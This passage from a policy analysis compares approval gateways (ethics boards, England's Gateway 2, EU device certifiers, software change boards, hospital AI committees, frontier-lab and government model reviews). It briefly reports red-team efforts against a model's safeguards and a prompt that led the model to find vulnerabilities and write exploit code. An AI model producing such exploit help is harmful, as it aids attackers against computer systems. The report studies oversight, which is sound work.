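The single-board rule may also push more work towards independent boards, which are separate from the institutions doing the research and often charge for their reviews. Their share of investigational drug research had already risen from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, while mergers reduced their number. Some policymakers worry that profit gives these boards a reason to review more studies less carefully. In an undercover test that GAO reported in 2009, one of three independent boards approved a plan for a medical device that didn't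 exist. The test shows that such a failure can happen, but three boards are too few to estimate how often, and GAO did not run the same test on university boards.

### England's Gateway 2

A fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017. According to Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator*, the inquiry found that building regulation was fragmented and often let the industry choose its own regulator, which gave regulators a commercial incentive to be lenient. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022, which made one national body, the Building Safety Regulator, responsible for high-rise residential buildings.

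Since October 2023, builders have needed this regulator's approval, at a stage called Gateway 2, before starting work. Gateway 2 is a single, mandatory review that can block a project, so it resembles the strictest AI proposals more closely than the ethics mandate does. It also covers alterations to existing buildings, including the removal of dangerous cladding.

The process is supposed to take 12 weeks, but Daniel Gayne, a construction journalist, reported delays of up to a year. In August 2025, the median approval for a new building took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved 39% of the applications it decided, according to Fire Safety Matters' *Gateway 2 approvals continue to rise reports BSR* (2026). That November, decisions on remediation of existing buildings took 44 weeks and the approval rate was 32%, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application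 data* (2026).

A House of Lords committee called the Building Safety Regulator's delays "unacceptable" in December 2025. Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025) reports that the committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of building work, but found that residents were waiting for dangerous cladding to be removed and that leaseholders' costs were rising. The committee also thought the delays put the government's target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029 at risk.

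The cladding cases show that a safety gateway can prolong a danger. When the regulator delays repairs to an occupied tower, the residents stay exposed to the old risk, whereas a delayed new tower has no residents yet. An AI gateway that required a full review of every update could similarly prolong a security risk by delaying the fix.

The committee recommended approving projects in stages. HBD Online's *Lords call for changes to Building Safety Regulator approvals* explains that builders would settle the critical fire and structural features first and submit less important details later. Judith Hackitt, whose review led to the new system, supported the idea.

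The Building Safety Regulator had already begun to reorganise. It set up an Innovation Unit for new buildings in August 2025 and sent applications in batches to outside suppliers for assessment. In February 2026 it issued its first update as a standalone body and promised a remediation plan that included more capacity. The plan began in April.

By 1 November 2026, decisions were much faster for new buildings and somewhat faster for remediation. The table gives the regulator's figures for the preceding 12 weeks. The table's last column comes from FIS (2026), a trade body for the interiors industry, and covers 11 May to 1 August.

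| Type of work | Decisions | Approved | Median time | Pending cases | Closed files that were invalid or withdrawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New buildings and conversions | 42 | 95% | 20 weeks | 183 | 25% |
| Remediation | 122 | 93% | 32 weeks | 292 | 15% |
| Health service buildings | 21 | 86% | 20 weeks | Not given | 32% |
| Refurbishment inside existing blocks | 218 | 91% | 30 weeks | 1,116 | 61% |

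The approval rates overstate applicants' chances because they exclude applications that were invalid or withdrawn. Between May and August, the regulator decided 340 applications and approved 82% of them, but another 300 were invalid or withdrawn. About 44% of all the applications it closed were approved.

The backlog has also grown. The Smoke Control Association's *Latest data reveals delays at Gateway Two* (2026) gives 1,367 live applications on 1 May. On 1 November there were 1,591 in the three types of work with published figures alone, so the total had risen by at least 16%. Most of the 1,591 were for refurbishment. About 39 new refurbishment applications arrive each week, so Little's law implies that they take about 29 weeks in total on average, close to the reported median.

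Reviews of new buildings could slow down again. Developers hurried to apply before a levy on new homes took effect on 1 October 2026. Applications for high-rise projects rose from 17 in July to 64 in September, then fell to 6. At 42 decisions every 12 weeks, the regulator would need about a year to decide the 183 pending cases. Some will drop out as invalid and the regulator may speed up, but the 20-week median covers only projects that have already completed review.

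The Building Safety Regulator reported that the number of older new-build cases, which the previous team had handled, fell from 91 to 2 in the first quarter of 2026, but only 22 of them had received decisions. Most of the older cases seem to have moved to the Innovation Unit, which ended the quarter with about 62 more cases than its own arrivals and decisions account for. The total number of pending new-build cases fell only from 152 to 146.

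### Too few reviewers or poor applications?

Builders blamed the Building Safety Regulator for the delays, while the regulator often blamed poor applications. In *Building control approval application data January 2026* (2026), the regulator acknowledged both problems and said that the plan for remediation would address the quality of applications and its own use of resources.

Poor applications are clearly part of the explanation. The Fire Protection Association's *BSR provides latest Gateway 2 data update* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator, remediation applications often lacked details needed to show compliance. It also reports that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster than poor ones. Applications resubmitted after a refusal take up capacity again, as in the queueing example of returned submissions.

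But incomplete paperwork can't explain the whole pattern, because remediation had the smallest share of invalid or withdrawn files and the longest median time. Remediation applications submitted in 2026 took 22 to 26 weeks, but the overall median was still 32 weeks because the regulator was clearing files from 2024.

The assessment also takes only a small part of the total time. Glover, in *Building Safety Regulator reports strong Gateway 2 approval numbers*, gives a median of four weeks from sending a case to a supplier to getting a full assessment back. For new buildings, that left about 18 of the 22 weeks for everything else, including initial checks, waiting, questions to the applicant and the final decision. The published figures don't divide those 18 weeks between the regulator and the applicant, so they don't settle which of them was responsible for the delay.

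The best evidence against the regulator's original process is that the median time for new buildings roughly halved in the year after the Innovation Unit opened, although the same industry was applying under the same law. The unit doesn't explain all of the improvement, because applicants also learned and the regulator published more guidance. From these figures, I think the early delays came mainly from how the regulator handled files, and many bad applications made them worse.

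The rise in approvals from 39% to 95% is harder to interpret. It could be due to better applications, to letting applicants correct mistakes during the review instead of refusing them, or to a lower standard. The regulator was under heavy political pressure to approve more homes, and the drug studies give some reason to worry about approvals made under pressure. There is no direct evidence that the regulator relaxed its standard, but the approval rate alone can't rule that out.

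### Many certifiers and a long queue

A company usually needs a certificate to sell a medical device in the European Union, unless the device is in the lowest-risk group. It applies to a notified body, a certifier (often a private company) that a national authority has approved. Manufacturers can choose among certifiers, but the system still had a serious queue, which suggests that competition between reviewers does not prevent queues.

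The EU adopted much stricter rules for medical devices in 2017 and applied them from 2021. Certifiers needed a new designation to work under them, and manufacturers needed new certificates even for devices already on sale. The *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) from Team-NB, the certifiers' association, shows that only 18 certifiers had been designated by 2020. The number rose to 42 in 2023.

Applications soon outnumbered decisions. *Survey of EU notified bodies shows backlog of device applications still growing* (McCarty, 2022) reported that in November 2022 more than 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire. In 2023 the EU extended the deadlines to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

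The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), conducted for the European Commission, surveys every certifier. Its running totals show how far certification fell behind.

| October | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates added in the past year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | Not given |
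| 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 3,609 |
| 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 4,898 |
| 2025 | 33,107 | 17,507 | 7,010 |

The gap between the two totals only approximates the backlog. The applications include some that certifiers refused, some that manufacturers withdrew and about 9,700 requests to change existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates, and some certifiers changed how they counted. Still, the gap nearly tripled in two years and began to shrink only in the third, when new applications fell by about half.

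Individual cases are still slow. In February 2026, 62% of the certifiers that had issued certificates for a manufacturer's quality system said a new certificate took 13 to 18 months from the contract. For certificates that also covered a product, 31% reported 19 to 24 months and 10% reported more than two years.

As in England, applicants cause part of the delay. Only 14 of 52 certifiers considered more than half of the submissions they received to be complete. IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025) reports that files spend an average of 58% of the process with the manufacturer and 42% with the certifier. At that average, a certificate that takes 15 months still spends more than six months with the certifier.

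Each certifier has its own waiting list and may assess only certain kinds of device, so having many certifiers did not create one large pool of reviewers. In the 2026 survey, the most common reason for refusal, at 30%, was that the manufacturer had applied to a certifier that wasn't authorised for the device. The work was also spread very unevenly across the 41 certifiers in Team-NB's survey. Two had issued more than 1,000 certificates each, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. Some of the smaller certifiers were newly designated, so their low totals don't prove that they had time to spare, but a manufacturer could clearly wait at one certifier while another had room.

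The designation process was itself a gateway, and it limited the supply of reviewers just as demand peaked. A similar shortage could affect a market of licensed AI assessors, or the certifiers that the EU AI Act relies on for some systems. If a government has to approve each assessor first, waiting for that approval can hold up every developer.

Certifiers expanded once they had been approved. By February 2026 there were 52 for medical devices, and yearly output nearly doubled between 2023 and 2025. A single European agency would have faced the same rush of applications, and these figures don't show whether it would have hired faster. The European case therefore shows that having several reviewers isn't enough to prevent a queue, but it doesn't show that a single reviewer would have done better.

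The Commission now seems to be trying deadlines. The *EU MDR & IVDR Update* from I3CGlobal, a consultancy that sells certification services, reports that new rules set maximum times of 30 days for reviewing an application and signing a contract, 120 for the quality audit, 90 for the technical documents and 20 for the decision. If these steps ran one after another, they would take 260 days, well below the times most certifiers report. The evidence from drug review is a reason to track the quality of decisions as well as their speed.

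There is little evidence on whether the stricter rules made devices safer. Certifiers had refused only about 3% of applications by February 2026, but they may have been lenient or may have made manufacturers fix problems first. The rules also affected what companies sell. RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) cites a study for the Commission in which more than half of device companies had reduced their product ranges. Some of the dropped products may have been poor or outdated, and others may have been useful but no longer worth the cost of certification.

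### Where before-and-after comparisons mislead

England changed the reviewer, the evidence that builders must provide and the point at which work can start all at once, so the delays at Gateway 2 do not prove that a single national reviewer causes delay. Europe tightened its rules without moving to a single reviewer and also had long delays. Stricter rules and too little capacity are therefore enough to produce a backlog, and it is unclear how much of England's backlog the government would have avoided by keeping several inspectors. The American ethics mandate comes closer to changing only the number of reviewers, and most of the measured time there was spent outside the board. However, its first years overlapped with the pandemic, which complicates the comparison.

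New arrangements also tend to look worse at first. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes a trial in which the first hospital waited 11 months for approval under a shared board, while later hospitals averaged one month. An assessment of Gateway 2 in August 2025 would have been much harsher than one in November 2026. But for AI, the early period may matter more than the long-run average. Gateway 2 took about three years to reach a 20-week median, and frontier labs would release several generations of models in that time.

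Institutions don't always get faster with experience. The National Cancer Institute's central board was about six years old when its median review took 157 days, and it became fast only after a deliberate redesign. When the stroke network renewed its agreements with hospitals in 2023, signing took an average of more than 100 days, compared with a median of about a month for the original agreements. Linke and colleagues think hospitals saw no urgency because the old agreements were still valid.

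Records of delay can also overstate the harm it does. In November 2026, England had 24,689 homes under construction after passing Gateway 2, and another 24,833 that had been approved but not started. Some builders of the unstarted homes were probably preparing the site, but others may have lacked money or buyers, in which case a faster decision would not have produced homes any sooner.

The figures capture almost none of the benefits. No new building that passed Gateway 2 had reached its final safety assessment by November 2026, and serious fires are too rare for a few years of data to show an improvement. The regulator's published approval rates also don't distinguish between designs that were safe from the start and dangerous ones that reviewers made builders correct.

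## Review boards inside software teams, hospitals and AI companies

A faulty software release often fails within hours, unlike an unsafe building, and a large company may make thousands of releases a year. Release approval boards are therefore a good place to study how review affects quality as well as speed, although an outage is much milder than the failures that frontier AI evaluators worry about.

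### Change boards and the DORA surveys

Many companies send significant software changes to a change advisory board before release. Its members are usually managers and specialists from outside the team that wrote the change. Companies set up these boards to catch mistakes or to comply with rules that stop people from approving their own work.

The best-known evidence against the boards comes from DORA, a research group now part of Google Cloud that surveys software workers. Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim used its surveys from 2014 to 2017 for their book *Accelerate* (2018), according to Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, they report that outside approval was associated with slower and less frequent releases and slower recovery from failures, and had "no correlation with change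 fail rate". They concluded that outside approval was worse than having no approval process.

DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2019* examined the question again with almost 1,000 respondents, mostly engineers and managers. It measured software delivery in four ways and sorted respondents into four groups. The table shows the best and worst groups.

| Measure | Elite (20% of respondents) | Low (12% of respondents) |
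| --- | --- | --- |
| How often the team releases changes | Several times a day | Between once a month and once every six months |
| Time from finished code to release | Less than a day | One to six months |
| Changes that harm the service and need a fix | 0–15% | 46–60% |
| Time to restore service after a failure | Less than an hour | A week to a month |

Respondents were 2.6 times as likely to be in the low-performing group if an outside board or a senior manager had to approve significant changes. If half of all respondents worked under such a process, about 17% of that half would be in the low-performing group, compared with about 7% of the other half. Most organisations with formal approval would therefore still perform better than the low group.

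DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes. It also tested whether slow approvals might cause failures by leading teams to release less often and put more changes into each release, since larger releases are more likely to go wrong. The data supported this explanation. AI labs that bundled updates to get through a slow review gateway would run the same risk.

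One line in the 2019 report seems to contradict this, but it is probably badly worded. It says earlier research found that heavyweight approval was "negatively correlated with change failure rates", which would mean fewer failures. However, the next paragraph cites the same 2014 survey as also finding no such benefit.

Understanding the process also seemed to help. Respondents who knew the steps a change had to go through and were confident of timely approval were 1.8 times as likely to be in the elite group. This fits the complaint from AI investors and executives that unpredictable review bothers them more than review itself.

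### Why the surveys cannot settle the cause

The evidence that review boards add delay is fairly convincing, partly because the claim is close to true by definition. The time from finished code to release includes any wait for approval, so a board that meets every two weeks will tend to lengthen it. The evidence on quality is much weaker. The low group combines slow delivery with frequent failures, so the 2.6 figure can't show how much formal approval has to do with either.

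The survey also measured approval and performance at the same time, so it can't show which came first. DORA notes that organisations often respond to bad releases by adding approvals. Companies with boards could therefore perform worse because fragile software led them to create the boards, even if the boards do no harm. Organisations with more than 5,000 employees also performed worse, and they tend to have heavier procedures and more entangled systems. DORA checked the effects of size and industry on performance, but it couldn't account for every difference between cautious and relaxed companies.

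The survey answers may also be biased. The same person described the approval process and its results, and someone frustrated by a board may give both a bad score. DORA recruited people through mailing lists, social media and its sponsors' contacts, and asked them to pass the survey on. It acknowledges that this probably limited the sample to organisations that already knew about DevOps, an approach that brings developers and operations staff together and favours small, frequent, automated releases. People who like that approach may also dislike boards.

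The survey also could not detect a modest improvement in quality, because it recorded failure rates in wide bands. The typical elite, high and medium performers all fell in the lowest band, 0–15%. If a review board had cut its company's failure rate from 8% to 4%, the company would have stayed in that band.

A more convincing study would follow teams before and after their company abolished its board, and compare them with similar teams whose board stayed. DORA's advice to move away from outside approval may be right, but its survey is better evidence that boards slow releases than that removing them would prevent failures.

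### What banks' own records add

Records of actual changes avoid some of these problems. For *Implementing technology change*, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, examined more than a million software and other technology changes that banks, insurers and other firms made in 2019. The report is based mainly on a sample of 23 firms. About 1.6% of changes caused an incident. On DORA's scale, a firm with that rate would fall in the same band as one with a failure rate eight times as high.

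Change boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms they rejected none all year. Still, 3.8% of major changes caused incidents. The FCA questioned whether the boards were effective, and their critics often cite the 90% figure.

That figure doesn't prove that the boards catch nothing. If about 4% of major changes are bound to fail, a perfect board would approve the other 96%. Teams may also prepare more carefully because they expect a review, or withdraw a weak proposal before the meeting. The boards with no rejections are more worrying, but even they could have prevented failures by asking for better tests or different release dates. Firms would need to record what the reviewers changed to find out whether boards catch anything.

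Emergency changes offer a rough comparison because firms speed up or shorten some of the usual checks for them. About 1.5% of the more than 33,000 emergency changes caused a new incident, slightly less than the overall rate. This could mean that the usual checks add little, but the FCA points out that staff may not open a new incident record when a change responds to an existing incident, and people may also be more careful in an emergency.

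Other findings support some kind of control. Firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones. Smaller, more frequent releases were also associated with better results, which agrees with DORA, but firms that used DevOps for more of their development had slightly more failures. With only 23 firms, any of these patterns could be due to chance or to the age of a firm's systems. The FCA drew no firm conclusion about DevOps.

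A separate survey by the research company Forrester points to the same distinction. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not correlate with availability, business results or failure rates, but effective change management correlated with much better availability. In Puppet and CircleCI's *2020 State of DevOps Report*, the firms with the most effective change management relied on automated testing and less rigid approval. Both findings are correlations, and neither suggests that companies should release software unchecked. The weakest arrangement seems to be one board that treats every change alike.

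### DORA's later reports

DORA's current guidance, *Streamlining change approval*, recommends that a colleague review each change during development, with automated tests and closer scrutiny of risky changes. The board would remain, but its role would be to coordinate teams, improve the process and advise on decisions that trade a launch date against business risk. The guidance still relies on the 2019 survey as evidence. DORA's *Core Model* lists streamlined change approval among the practices that predict good software delivery.

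DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and sorted their teams into groups. About 17% of respondents were in teams it calls "constrained by process", which had stable systems but high burnout and little useful output. Another 15% were in slower teams that did valuable, high-quality work without burnout. Slow delivery can therefore accompany either good or bad work, but the labels are DORA's interpretation and don't show that a review board caused the difference.

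The 2025 report calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth, because nearly 40% of respondents were in teams that did well on both. But comparing teams can't rule out a trade-off within a team. A skilled team with modern systems may be faster and more reliable than a struggling one, and still make more mistakes if its manager halves the time for testing. The report also found that greater use of AI went with both higher throughput and less stable releases, which suggests some tension between speed and stability.

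AI also seems to be shifting work towards reviewers. According to Kodus' *DORA 2026*, a summary by a company that sells code review tools, DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI predicts extra effort to review AI-written code and more pressure on approvals. This is consistent with the software company He and colleagues studied, where each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

### Hospital committees for clinical AI

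Hospitals use AI for tasks such as predicting which patients may develop sepsis and how long patients will stay. Many of these tools don't have a national regulator's approval, so some hospitals have set up their own review gateways.

Duke University's health system has one of the best documented. Its committee, Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight, reviews, approves and manages predictive models meant for patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight*. As *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* explains, a model goes through four phases with checkpoints along the way:

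- During development, the team tests the model on past patients.
- In silent evaluation, the model runs on current patients, but clinicians don't see its output.
- In effectiveness evaluation, clinicians use it on a limited scale and the team measures whether it helps.
- After general deployment, the hospital keeps monitoring it.

Silent evaluation could catch problems that tests on past data would miss, such as a change in how staff record a symptom. Adding reviewers can't shorten it, though. If a hospital sees 10 cases of a condition a month and needs 100 to judge the model, the phase lasts 10 months even if the committee has no backlog. The closest equivalent for a frontier model would be a release to a limited number of users. That could go faster because many people can use the model at once, but it would be a poor way to look for rare catastrophic misuse.

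*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the Duke system covered 52 models when its designers published their account in 2022. This shows that a single hospital committee can handle dozens of tools, but not how long the tools waited or whether patients were safer as a result.

Stanford Health Care's data science team assesses whether AI tools are fair, useful and reliable through a process called FURM. The team uses simulation to estimate how much a tool would help, given how many staff could act on its predictions. It also projects the costs, reviews the ethics and plans how to monitor the tool. Alison Callahan and colleagues described the first six assessments in 2024, and only two of the tools had moved on to planning and implementation. The other four may have been safe, since even an accurate warning system can fail a FURM assessment if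 the hospital has too few nurses to respond to it.

Some committees limit their workload by narrowing what they cover. The committee at UW Health in Wisconsin oversees models that affect clinical care but not, for example, a model that predicts whether a patient will pay. According to *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, the committee may also skip AI in an approved medical device if the hospital can't modify the AI and its performance is well understood. It requires tests on the hospital's own data for the tools it covers, including those from outside vendors.

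This local test is a reason for each hospital to do its own review, because the same sepsis model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients or records. Repeating the review of the vendor's basic method at 50 hospitals would add much less. Hospitals could therefore share that part and keep the local test, much as the single ethics board was supposed to leave each site to check its own staff and equipment.

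Supporters of local committees also see them as a way to avoid a national queue. *Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* argues that the FDA and Europe's certifiers would struggle with the volume if they had to review every such tool, and proposes regulating the organisations that develop and adapt tools for local use. This argument about capacity includes no measurement of delay, and it assumes that hospitals can find enough expert reviewers.

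In *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight*, a 2026 interview study of research ethics committees in Tanzania, the head of one committee's secretariat says AI studies often create backlogs when outside reviewers are unavailable. Staff had to arrange extra meetings and follow-ups while doing other jobs. These committees approve research rather than the routine use of AI tools, and interviews can't show how long the delays were. Still, a small hospital could easily face the same shortage, and it would have fewer experts to call on than Duke or Stanford.

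### Who approves a release at an AI company

Frontier AI developers also have internal gateways, which they describe in published safety frameworks. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. At Anthropic, the policy in force in 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI later proposed a similar role for CAISI to that of its own Safety Advisory Group, in which the reviewers advise and someone else decides.

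Most companies' frameworks are vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The frameworks often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto, and many used phrases like "may consider" for serious steps such as pausing development. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit.

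These scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The benchmark came from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, a co-author of the study, and another group might have weighted the criteria differently. But an impossible standard could only partly explain the low scores, because a company that combined the best practices found across the 12 would have scored 54% overall and 75% on governance, against a median of 20%.

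Stelling and colleagues also found that several companies measure risk relative to what competitors have released. OpenAI's 2025 framework, for example, allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This avoids delaying a model when the delay would prevent little harm, but one careless release could also lower the standard at other companies.

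Even a careful internal board may not know what to look for. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A board that receives an incomplete list of risks can approve a model without considering an important risk.

### Compressed testing at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its newest models from several months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. The newspaper relied largely on anonymous sources, who blamed competitive pressure.

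METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publicly made a milder version of the complaint. It wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and with simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have drawn out better performance. Capability tests tend to miss real capabilities rather than report false ones, because a tester who fails to get dangerous help from a model may only have needed another week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing.

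OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. Better tools can fit more testing into a week, so a shorter period doesn't prove that the tests were worse. But automated tests mostly check for known problems.

The Financial Times also reported criticism that companies often ran safety tests on earlier versions of a model instead of the one they released. OpenAI said the versions it tested were basically identical to the final ones. An early test result applies to the released model only if later training didn't change anything important.

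All of this happened without a mandatory government gateway. In the queueing examples, each review took a fixed amount of time and the release date moved, whereas at OpenAI, by these accounts, the launch date stayed fixed and the testing got shorter. An internal gateway under commercial pressure may therefore review poorly while causing almost no visible delay, and an outsider who measured only total time would think it was working well.

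The companies now have more legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues explain that California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation is unclear. Developers can comply with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A law that holds a company to its own framework will not protect testing time if the framework doesn't guarantee any. It also gives the company a reason to keep its commitments vague. Outside auditors and government testers have since become more involved, but a lab that submits its model late can reduce their testing time in the same way.

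### Meta's plan to automate risk reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its product risk assessments. Meta uses these assessments to judge whether a new feature on Instagram, WhatsApp or Facebook could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. Until then, human reviewers had to approve most changes before launch.

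Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an immediate decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and the requirements the team must meet before launch. Human reviewers look at a project if it involves new kinds of risk or if the team asks them to.

Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. There is a good argument for automating low-risk decisions. Suppose human reviewers spend 90% of their time on reviews, and the 10% of projects they still review take three times as long as the average. Those projects would fill only about 27% of their time, so they could examine each one much more closely. This benefit would disappear if Meta cut its review staff in proportion.

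Critics inside and outside Meta worried about which projects would count as low-risk. NPR reported that the internal documents showed Meta was considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. A former executive told NPR that faster launches with less scrutiny would increase risk. Zvika Krieger, once Meta's director of responsible innovation, said that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that companies judge them on how quickly they launch products. He said earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks.

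This objection is strongest at the first step, where the product team's own answers decide whether a person looks at its project. If the team honestly misunderstands something, the project can skip human review completely. Meta could measure how often this happens by sending a random sample of automatically approved projects to people who don't know the AI system's decision. An audit that only checked whether teams had met the listed requirements would overlook risks missing from the list.

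The plan also fits frontier models less well. Sorting changes makes sense for a company that makes many small product changes and can usually reverse a bad one. A lab releases a new frontier model only a few times a year, so it has less to gain from skipping the human review and more to lose from a wrong label.

### Who pays for delay and who gets the blame

The reviewers in these three settings all work inside the organisation that wants to use or release the product, but their incentives differ.

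| | Software change board | Hospital AI committee | AI company's release decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who bears the cost of delay | The development team and the company | Patients and staff the tool might help | The company, which may lose ground to rivals |
| Who is harmed by a failure | The company and its customers | The hospital's patients | Possibly people with no connection to the company |
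| Who is likely to get the blame | The team that made the change, and perhaps the board | The hospital and the clinician | The company, if anyone can trace the harm to its model |
| Where the reviewers sit | Outside the team but inside the company | Inside the hospital, but often independent of the vendor | Inside the developer, below or among the executives who decide on the launch |

A hospital is in the best position to be impartial when it reviews a vendor's tool. It loses little by turning down a product it didn't build, and a failure would hurt its own patients. Impartiality is harder when the hospital developed the model itself. Duke's committee includes leaders from its medical school and health system, according to Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, so its members may be independent of a given project team but still belong to the institution that wants the project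 to succeed.

Delays hurt decision-makers at an AI company immediately, while much of the harm from wrongly approving a system could fall on people outside the company. Drug regulators face nearly the opposite incentive, because visible harm from an approved drug encourages caution. An AI company's internal board is therefore more likely to be too lenient than too slow, unless liability, reputation or its members' own convictions make it more cautious.

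This also limits how far the software evidence applies to AI. DORA warns that board members far removed from a change may not understand its implications, which is a good reason to let close colleagues review it. Those colleagues also have a reason to catch an outage, since their own team will have to fix it. They have much less reason to spend an extra month looking for a danger that would hurt people elsewhere. For that kind of risk, an AI company could let the engineers who know the model run the tests and give the release decision to someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch. Of the 12 companies Stelling and colleagues assessed, only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in any detail.

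## Government review of frontier models in the United States and Britain

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models it had just released, and two weeks later it got OpenAI to limit the launch of a third. For about two years before that, government testers had examined frontier models but left the release decision to the developers. The public dates of the June cases show how long the government held each model back and, less clearly, how much of that time was spent on testing.

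### CAISI's tests before June

CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. It has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. In May 2026 it announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so all five major American labs were giving the government early access, according to *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware).

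The official announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, is *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It reports more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased. If CAISI did all of these under its agreements, it completed between one and a half and two and a half evaluations a month. But the agreements also cover tests after release, so the number of pre-release reviews may be much smaller. The announcement doesn't give start and finish dates, so review times can't be calculated from the total.

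These evaluations don't seem to have held up many launches. When officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, Axios described it as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. CAISI had therefore completed more than 40 evaluations without any such request. Labs may have planned their launches around the tests, and some may have lost a few days without saying so, but a government test evidently doesn't have to delay a release by much.

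Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what it can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified facilities. CAISI has no power to act on what it finds and no permanent legal standing. This year the White House removed CAISI's first-choice director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job, reportedly because of his ties to the company.

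### The executive order of 2 June

The White House spent the spring deciding how far to go beyond these agreements. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that an early draft of the executive order would have made review mandatory, and that a later one would have given the government 90 days with each model. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a version in late May. Trump signed the final version on 2 June.

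The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they share it with "other trusted partners". The public launch may come later still, so a model could take well over 30 days to reach the public.

The government also doesn't have to decide anything by the end of the 30 days, so the period isn't a review deadline in the usual sense. The order has no rule for missed deadlines, and a developer whose model is still being tested on day 30 can in principle release it.

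The director of the NSA decides which models count as covered, using a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer can ask for a ruling while the model is in development. This should help with planning, although a developer that doesn't know the threshold can't easily predict the ruling.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep their other powers. A legal commentary on Mondaq warned that participation might prove "closer to de facto mandatory in practice", because a lab that refused could face national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

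### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

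At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The directive gave no details of the security concern.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and all of them could write the same exploit code.

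If that is right, the shutdown deprived attackers of very little and was probably a false rejection. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and the government's letter contained no analysis to compare with it. Outsiders can still test the claim, because Anthropic named specific models and several of them were publicly available.

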